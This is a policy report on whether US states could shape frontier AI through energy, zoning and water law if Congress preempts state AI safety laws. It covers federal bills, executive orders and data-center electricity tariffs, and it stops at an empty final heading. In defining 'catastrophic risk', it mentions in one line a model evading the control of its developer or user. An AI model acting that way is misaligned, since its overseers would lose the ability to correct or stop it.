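# Can States Shape Frontier AI Through Energy and Land-Use Law If Federal Law Overrides Their Safety Rules?

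## What are states trying to do, and what stands in their way?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws meant to lower the chance that such a model contributes to a catastrophe. President Trump and members of both parties in Congress want federal law to override such laws, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute that does so. If it does, states will still have their long-standing powers over electricity sales, land use and water withdrawals, and frontier AI depends on electricity, land and water. It is unclear whether those powers would give a state real influence over the models or only over the buildings that house them.

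### What frontier AI needs

To train a model, developers run thousands of specialised chips in sync for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Inference means running the finished model for users, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Both happen in data centers, which are essentially warehouses full of chips with heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

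The state safety laws apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A leading AI chip from 2023 sustains about 400 trillion operations a second in training, so one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws more than a kilowatt. By a rough estimate, the whole cluster would therefore draw more than 100 megawatts, about the average demand of 80,000 American homes. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but developers have tended to use the gains to train larger models.

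Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Some operators remove the heat by evaporating water, which uses less electricity but more water than the chillers and closed loops that others rely on. The developer also needs a large plot near a high-capacity transmission line, and either a supply contract with a utility or its own generators. It usually needs zoning approval, building permits and an air permit for the backup generators as well. State and local officials decide most of these matters.

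### The three frontier safety laws

California moved first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The three laws share one template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They cover developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold and place the heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

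The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher threshold of 100 people for New York, and an extra test of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures match the bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025, before amendments brought it close to California's law.

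A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risk, protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and responds to incidents. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and it must report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

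| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | Local AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | None | Barred |
| New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None | Law is silent |
| Illinois | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly | Barred |

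These laws require disclosure and back that requirement with fines, but none requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. In New York and Illinois, the fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The laws still affect developers' practices beyond the three states, because a company that sells one model nationwide is unlikely to build a separate compliance program for each state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws' shared template a de facto national standard.

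All three laws let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, though Illinois accepts only a standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier AI. Zoning is largely a local power, so an Illinois town that openly used zoning to make AI safer could conflict with state law before federal law became an issue.

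### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. Courts recognise three kinds, described in Heflin's (2023) report for the Congressional Research Service, *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The federal pensions law of 1974 has an unusually broad provision of this kind, which supersedes state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. The radiation safety of nuclear plants is one such field. Conflict preemption occurs when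 nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court set aside Illinois licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers because they obstructed a federal scheme for workplace safety.

In all three, the court tries to establish what Congress intended. Heflin notes that when Congress legislates in an area of traditional state authority, courts should find implied preemption only if that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". An express preemption clause makes intent much easier to establish, though a court must still decide how far the clause extends.

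Congress also may not just forbid states to legislate on a subject; it has to regulate the private actors involved (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). Their history of earlier technologies finds that Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it removed state ones, and has rarely barred states from a whole policy area. It acted mainly to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a state whose rules would bind everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, and saw no chaos of conflicting state laws yet. The laws enacted since then weaken the complaint about conflicting rules, because they are so alike, but strengthen the complaint that a few large states are setting policy for the whole country.

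### The police power, and why energy, land and water are state matters

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, while states have a general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. This authority is called the police power, and most of the law that governs a building site comes from it.

The federal government and the states have long shared authority over electricity, and the states' role is large. Federal regulators oversee wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Each state's public utility commission sets retail rates and terms of service for the utilities it regulates, and state law largely governs which power plants get built. Even when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, as Heflin recounts, it left the states their established role over the generation, sale and transmission of electricity. States mostly delegate land use to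 cities and counties, and the Supreme Court upheld zoning as a use of the police power in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). State law also largely determines who may draw water from a river or an aquifer, under rules that differ considerably between the wet East and the dry West.

Habit partly explains this pattern, but so does an economic argument. As Fu and Phillips-Robins describe it, an issue should be governed by the most local government able to manage it and to bear the full effects of its choices. A strained grid or a falling water table mainly affects people nearby, while a frontier model trained in one state has users in all fifty. The same argument therefore favors a federal rule for models and state and local rules for the sites that run them.

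### Federal pressure since 2025

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a provision in the 2025 budget bill. It would have restrained most of these laws for years without setting any federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

President Trump then tried other means, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It ordered the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with listed laws were to lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies were also to consider withholding other grants from states unless they promised not to enforce such laws. The order also asked the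 President's advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare most state law on data center infrastructure.

In the spring of 2026, federal pressure swayed several state legislatures without any court ruling. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an update from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, traces a Tennessee bill on frontier models and companion chatbots. The bill's Republican sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, praised it at a hearing on March 24. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier model provisions. Missouri legislators heard that an AI liability bill might cost the state $900 million in broadband funds. Frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Florida stalled or were narrowed. Illinois, which has a Democratic government, passed its law despite the pressure.

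There has been less action in court. On April 9, 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and later that month the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department did not answer when a reporter asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request for an injunction, and had repealed the law by July. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over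 Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

Neither case concerned a frontier safety law, and no task force suit against one was publicly known by early December. The Justice Department's argument in the Colorado case would not transfer easily to such a law, because it relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety framework. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a newer group with a different job, which is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

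Congress, meanwhile, has moved toward preempting state AI laws and replacing them with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could suspend all three frontier safety laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In July the sponsors introduced a reworked version, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a further update, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill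 would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election but that a federal standard has become possible. A Democratic Congress may well ask for stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption. Any bill will still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

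Until Congress passes a bill, the three laws stand. An executive order alone cannot displace a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause does not make the President's policy supreme law. The President can send lawyers to court, attach conditions to money where Congress has allowed it, and ask agencies to use powers they already have. Order 14365 does all of this, and its request for legislation suggests that the White House knows these measures are not enough. Everything about the states' fallback powers therefore depends on whether Congress acts and how it words the law.

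### Four senses of leverage

If Congress overrides state AI safety laws, a state that turns to its powers over energy, land and water might have any of four goals, and it could have one without the others.

A state might want to stop a project, for example through a moratorium, a legal pause on permits or construction. It can plausibly stop a data center within its borders. Stopping frontier AI would be much harder, because it would work only if the developer had nowhere else to build.

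Slowing AI development is a more modest goal. A permit dispute or a long wait for a grid connection can delay a developer by months. How much that matters depends on whether the developer has spare capacity elsewhere and on what people do with the extra time.

A state can also raise costs for developers. Many states already have some form of large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms, such as minimum payments or exit fees, for customers that use very large amounts of electricity. These tariffs protect other ratepayers from paying for equipment that a data center may never use. But a developer with enough money can pay the extra costs without changing its behavior.

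Finally, states could try to change how developers behave, for instance by offering power or land only to companies that publish a safety framework or admit outside auditors. This comes closest to what California, New York and Illinois set out to do, because such conditions can affect how a company tests and guards its model, while a delayed or more expensive data center may still run the same one. It is also the approach that a court would most easily recognise as a preempted safety law under another name.

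## What would a federal AI law leave to the states?

A federal AI law could leave data centers entirely to the states or take over decisions about where companies build them, depending on a few words in its preemption clause. In May 2025 the House passed a clause broad enough that it might have overridden some state data center rules, but the bills written since then focus on AI models.

### The House moratorium of 2025

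The provision that the Senate removed in July 2025 began in the House budget bill as a ten-year "moratorium" on enforcing state laws, not on construction. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would plainly have covered a duty to publish a safety framework. Whether it would have covered a rule about data centers was less clear, because the bill defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs at least partly on AI.

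The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents state lawmakers, read the ban broadly. In a letter of May 13, 2025, it warned a House committee that the ban would bypass states' authority over permitting, construction and operation of data centers, raise costs for ratepayers and jeopardize zoning decisions. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* makes the fullest case for this reading. The group, the advocacy arm of a left-leaning think tank, wrote the report during the 2026 campaign to embarrass Republicans who were running on local control of data centers.

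The best evidence that the House bill's ban reached zoning is one of its exceptions, which spared state laws whose main purpose and effect was to "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" to help AI adoption. Congress would have little need to exempt helpful zoning laws if the ban did not cover zoning at all. But Center for American Progress Action goes too far in arguing that these words make sense only for data centers. Cities also set zones and routes for delivery robots and driverless cars, which are AI systems on any definition.

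Other parts of the text support a narrower reading. The reference to interstate commerce fits a product better than a building, and a data center does not itself "operate using" AI in the way a chatbot does. A court might well have treated the building separately from the AI systems inside it. But a county attorney could not have counted on that, and Center for American Progress Action notes that private companies, as well as the federal government, could have sued to enforce the ban.

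On either view, much ordinary regulation would have remained in force. The bill exempted criminal laws and generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so a noise limit for all industrial buildings would have survived. The laws at risk were those that singled out data centers. Center for American Progress Action's examples include a New Jersey law that requires special electricity rules for data centers and New York's one-year pause on the largest ones.

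The Senate Commerce Committee's text of June 5, 2025, replaced the direct ban on state AI laws with a condition on federal funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. The full Senate later dropped the idea.

### What the White House would spare

In Section 8 of Executive Order 14365, the President told his advisers to draft a preemption bill, but not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on certain subjects. One of these subjects, in the text printed in the Federal Register, is "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

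The last six words allow two readings. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats them as a sign that the administration will seek to preempt state law on data center permitting. The grammar partly supports this reading, since "other than" removes something from a list of protected state laws. For example, the advisers could propose a one-year deadline for every state permit on a large industrial project. The deadline would benefit data centers along with factories and pipelines, and it would override a state's slower review of data centers.

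The narrower reading relies on the words "generally applicable". A reform that covers every kind of construction is not really an AI measure, and the phrase may only keep the exception from blocking routine permitting bills, including bills that speed up only federal reviews. State rules written for data centers would then stay protected. Under either reading, the advisers could not propose a special federal override of data center zoning. The readings differ only on whether a general reform could also override state data center rules.

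Section 8 restricts only what the advisers may recommend, and Congress can ignore it. The order's litigation task force and funding conditions have no matching exception for data centers. Since the order does not define "State AI law", the administration could at least try to use both against a data center statute.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a short national policy framework recommending AI legislation to Congress. The framework would stop states from regulating AI development and would override other state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It would preserve general laws against fraud and harm to children, rules for a state's own use of AI, and state zoning authority over where AI infrastructure is built. This makes the narrower reading of the order more plausible. But data centers also need electricity and water, and the framework has no similar protection for state electricity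 rates or water permits. It also urges Congress to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, so an attack on state electricity tariffs that have the same aim would be odd.

### Bills aimed at model development

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The draft's definition of development, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), covers a developer's acts before it deploys a model, such as setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. The definition does not cover running a finished model for users or constructing a building.

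A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists exceptions to the draft's preemption section for laws of general applicability, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The section would expire after three years, and DLA Piper notes that the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would too. Unless Congress acted again, the states would regain their powers when the federal rules ended.

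Lawyers disagree about how far "specifically regulating" extends. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reads it as narrower than "relating to", which can cover a law that merely refers to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that openly name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The Court treated California's ban on selling certain pork as a rule for slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate.

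On this view, the draft would displace far more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would probably displace a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly chatbot laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train their models. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock overlooks the word "model". Many businesses build AI applications on someone else's model, and Section 121 concerns only the development of the model. The reply is fair, but it does not address Bullock's point about rules that can be met only during training.

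The disagreement matters less for data centers, because under either view a height limit or a minimum electricity payment does not regulate how anyone trains a model. But if a state allowed large training runs only in data centers whose tenants had passed a safety audit, Bullock's approach would make that rule very hard to defend.

Obernolte and Trahan then moved the frontier provisions into a stand-alone bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. They introduced this bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause, in the text released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), drops the general phrase about development and lists three subjects:

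- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- audits and other outside checks of that work
- reports of safety incidents to government

No state or locality could adopt or enforce a requirement on these subjects that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The sponsors intend the clause to override existing laws too, although the word "new" could suggest that those laws would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Unlike Section 121, the clause has no expiry date.

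The list leaves states little room to regulate disclosure, audits or incident reports, but more room than Section 121 to limit training itself. The clause would not cover a state cap on the size of training runs, for example, though a developer could still argue that the cap obstructed the federal scheme. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Federal officials could suspend work on that ground only through this power, but the restriction would not apply to state officials.

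But the clause covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", which is broad enough to include a zoning condition or an order from a public utility commission. Its definition of auditing also covers requirements that a developer obtain a certification, or open its model to inspectors, in connection with training or release. A county rule that gave building permits only to developers with an outside safety audit would therefore conflict with the clause. The same condition might fall outside the clause if it applied to a data center landlord that neither trains nor owns models, because the bill protects only AI developers. Later versions of the bill could close that gap.

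The Senate draft is harder to assess because its negotiators have not published the text. According to Stan, citing Reuters, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks, and the bill would apply to the most capable models. Its effect on data center rules will depend on whether it overrides only state rules for models, as the House bills do, or comes closer to the 2025 wording.

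Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's report, reports that the draft would preempt certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Hashim (2026) mainly objects, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, that the draft's federal powers are much weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. States would thus lose similar powers under either bill but get less federal protection under Anthropic's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the text as a translation of the company's published ideas for a few congressional offices, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company has since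 conceded that the preemption wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The table shows how each proposal would affect three state rules: a zoning rule that limits where data centers can be built, an electricity tariff that sets minimum payments for data centers, and a law that requires AI developers to publish a safety framework.

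| Proposal | Data center zoning rule | Data center electricity tariff | Model safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Blocked for ten years |
| Executive Order 14365, Section 8 (limits on the advisers' proposal) | Spared, except perhaps from general permitting reform | Probably spared | Open to preemption |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Kept | Not mentioned, probably kept | Overridden |
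| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Kept | Kept | Suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kept | Kept | Overridden with no end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Overridden, extent unknown |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Apparently kept | Apparently kept | Partly overridden, wording under revision |

Where the table marks a state rule as "kept" under the two House bills, the rule survives because the preemption clause does not cover it. A savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law, would protect it better. Both bills make an exception for "generally applicable" laws, but a rule written only for data centers may not count as one. If a committee added a few words about computing infrastructure to the preemption clause, the exception might not save such a rule.

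### How Congress has taken over siting before

Congress could also override much more state law than any of these texts would. Its power over interstate commerce almost certainly extends to data centers that serve customers in every state, and Congress has overridden local objections to other kinds of infrastructure.

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress left zoning decisions about cell towers to local governments but put limits on them. A town may not ban wireless service, favor one carrier over a competitor, or take an unreasonable time to decide an application. It must put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. The Federal Communications Commission later interpreted "reasonable time" as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. The Supreme Court confirmed that the agency could interpret the statute this way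 in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013).

The act also forbids a town to reject a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions, as long as the tower meets federal emission limits. Residents who fear radiation can still object to the tower's height or appearance, but the town may not act on their fear. Congress could write a nearly identical clause for AI. Counties would keep their zoning codes but could no longer consider the risks of the models inside a data center. Such a clause would hurt a state that hoped to use land-use law for AI safety more than a deadline would.

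Congress was much more forceful with liquefied natural gas terminals. In 2004 California's public utility commission claimed authority over a proposed terminal at Long Beach, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate gas and electricity, disagreed. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 settled the dispute by giving FERC exclusive authority to approve or deny the siting, construction and operation of these terminals. It preserved state powers under three federal environmental laws on air, water and coastal planning.

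A dispute in Maryland shows how much those exceptions can matter. Baltimore County changed its zoning code to keep a terminal out of Sparrows Point, on the Chesapeake Bay. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the 2005 act preempted the change. Maryland then used its authority under the Clean Water Act to refuse to certify that dredging for the project would meet state water quality standards. The same court upheld the refusal in 2009, and the developer never built the terminal.

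The 2005 act also created a federal backup for approving power lines, but it achieved much less than Congress wanted. The Department of Energy could designate corridors where the grid was congested, and FERC could then permit a line there if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that rejecting a line did not count as withholding approval, so states could avoid federal permitting by rejecting lines promptly. Another court threw out the first corridors in 2011, partly because the department had not consulted the states properly. Congress amended the law in 2021 to cover outright refusals, but FERC issued no permits under this power in its first twenty years.

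A federal siting law for data centers could therefore range from setting deadlines to creating a full federal permit, and its effect would depend largely on what it left to the states. A permit that replaced zoning but preserved state water law could still let a state block a project, as the Sparrows Point case shows. Congress would also need to give a federal agency the staff and the will to use its authority.

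A federal takeover of data center siting is politically unlikely for now. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, while no vote on AI regulation was in sight. Republican candidates in Arizona, Iowa, Michigan and Wisconsin called for local decisions on data centers during the 2026 campaign, according to Center for American Progress Action. Members who campaigned on local control would find it awkward to vote for federal siting a few months later, though a national security argument could change their minds.

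### Data centers on federal land

The federal government can avoid some local opposition without a new preemption law, because it owns more than a quarter of the country's land. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, directed the Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to make suitable sites available for data centers. It covers AI projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about the size of the training cluster described earlier. The order also speeds up federal environmental reviews and permits for large projects on private land, but it does not override state or local permits.

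The Department of Energy chose four of its sites the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies leases on about 3,100 acres across five bases, including Edwards in California.

State law applies to private companies on most federal land unless it conflicts with federal law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company that mined in a national forest. The Court assumed that federal law barred the state from deciding how the land was used, but it allowed the state to limit environmental damage. A data center developer that leased similar land might be exempt from county zoning but still have to meet state pollution limits.

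Some military bases and other federal sites are "enclaves", where the state gave up its jurisdiction to the federal government. State laws passed after the transfer generally do not apply there unless Congress allows them. A new state data center law would therefore usually not apply inside an enclave, even to a private tenant.

Federal land is less useful to AI developers than its total area suggests, because much of it lies in remote or dry parts of the West, far from large power lines and fiber-optic cables. The Department of Energy's four sites are more practical because they already have heavy electrical equipment and, in some cases, room for new nuclear plants. But a developer there may still need a power line across private land, water from a source the state controls, or backup electricity from a local utility, and the state keeps some influence over each of these.

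## How much control do states have over electricity for data centers?

States control much of what a data center needs from its local utility, including the terms on which it gets service and the approval of new power plants. They do not control the interstate grid or, outside Texas, wholesale electricity prices. A developer with its own generators can also avoid many state rules. Electricity is a small share of the cost of a frontier data center, so a state can often hurt a developer more by delaying its power than by charging more for it.

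### The line Congress drew in 1935

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts. No federal agency could set it either. Congress closed this gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. Under that law, FERC now regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and most power plants. Interstate transmission includes most high-voltage lines on the country's two big connected grids, even lines that never leave a state. Nuclear reactors and most private dams also need a federal license.

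Federal and state decisions about electricity affect each other, and the Supreme Court ruled on the boundary between their powers twice in 2016. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, it let FERC set payments for customers who cut their use when demand was high, because the payments were part of the wholesale market. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, it struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new power plant a different price from the one it earned in a federally regulated auction. A state may therefore approve, refuse or encourage a power plant, but it may not set the plant's wholesale price.

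Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only limited ties to neighboring grids. Most electricity sold there is therefore not legally in interstate commerce, so Texas regulators decide many questions that FERC decides elsewhere. No other mainland state has as much authority over a data center's power supply.

### From a request for service to first power

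The table compares who would decide each step if a developer wanted 1 gigawatt for a new campus in Ohio or Texas. Ohio is in the region run by PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

| Step | Who decides in Ohio | Who decides in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Request for service | Local utility, under state law | Local utility, under state law |
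| Study of whether the grid can carry the load | Owner of the transmission lines and PJM, increasingly under FERC rules | Utility and ERCOT, under state rules |
| Contract and financial security | Utility, on terms the state commission approves | Utility, on terms the state commission approves |
| New transmission lines | State board for the route, FERC for most of the charges | State commission for both |
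| New power plants | State board for the plant, FERC for its connection to the grid | State agencies and ERCOT |
| Price of the electricity itself | Competing suppliers, in a wholesale market that FERC oversees | Competing suppliers, in a wholesale market that the state oversees |
| Emergency cuts | PJM for the total, utilities for which customers lose power | ERCOT for the total, utilities under state rules |

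The Ohio and Texas commissions don't set the price of the electricity itself for a customer this large, because both states let suppliers compete. They control only the delivery charges and connection terms. A commission has more influence over price in a state such as Georgia, where one utility owns the plants and sells the power. It also has more say over timing, because it must approve the utility's plans for new plants. In December 2025, Georgia's commission approved almost 10 gigawatts of new supply, mainly for data centers. If it had refused, many of those data centers would probably have waited years for power.

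### What a utility may refuse or demand

A utility usually has the exclusive right to deliver power in its territory, and in return state law requires it to serve customers there on reasonable terms. This duty to serve means a utility cannot refuse to serve a data center because it dislikes the tenant's AI models. But it does not have to provide a gigawatt immediately, and it can ask the customer to pay for new equipment. Regulators may also approve different terms for groups of customers that differ in cost or risk. A legislature can change the duty itself, within constitutional limits.

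Grid operators have little power to refuse new customers. In a complaint to FERC, PJM's independent market monitor argued that PJM must ensure there is enough generation and transmission before data centers connect, and asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make them wait. RTO Insider reported that FERC rejected the complaint as procedurally inadequate but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues". The decision left the problem mostly with utilities and state regulators.

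States have responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which are spreading, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, has one of the best-known. It stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the load. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff for new data centers above 25 megawatts. These data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years including a ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford this, and pay a fee if they leave early.

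After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that requests had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the drop probably came from speculative projects, since developers often request power from several utilities for a single data center. A company that really intended to use a gigawatt for 12 years would lose little by promising to pay for 85 percent of it. By removing weak projects from the queue, the tariff may have helped the strongest ones get power sooner.

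Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 puts data centers and similar customers above 20 megawatts in a separate rate class, so that households do not pay for the grid expansion these customers need. These customers must sign contracts of at least ten years with minimum payments. But the act applies only to investor-owned utilities, and a customer-owned cooperative serves many of Amazon's data centers in eastern Oregon. State commissions often have little authority over the rates of cooperatives and city utilities, so a statewide tariff can fail to cover some of the state's largest electricity users.

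### Texas: study fees, emergency cuts and a pause

The Texas Legislature went further than Ohio's regulators when it passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. The law covers new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, a threshold that regulators may lower. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, a developer must prove it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial grid study, put up financial security, and disclose any similar request for power elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to drop its request for this site.

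Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT can also have utilities order large customers to switch to backup generators or reduce their use when it runs short of power and has used its other market tools. Most large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during controlled blackouts. These duties protect the grid but would do little to restrain AI. If emergency orders stopped a campus for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1 percent of its running time, and backup generators could cover some of that.

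In September 2026, Texas's utility commission adopted detailed connection rules that were softer than its draft (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) gives the terms. The commission kept a flat study fee of $100,000 but dropped a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have come to $50 million for a 1-gigawatt campus. Utilities must report a project's unused capacity to ERCOT after the project falls 24 months behind schedule, instead of six.

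Texas paused many projects while the commission was finishing these rules. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process and told regulators to let none advance until it was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Requests for new connections had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of them. Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) reports that ERCOT then delayed "Batch Zero", its first joint review of large requests.

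Texas Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals was narrower than the announcement implied. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but many other projects fell outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, aimed to finish the governor's data center audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). The state's environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18 (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026).

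### What the Energy Department proposed to move to Washington

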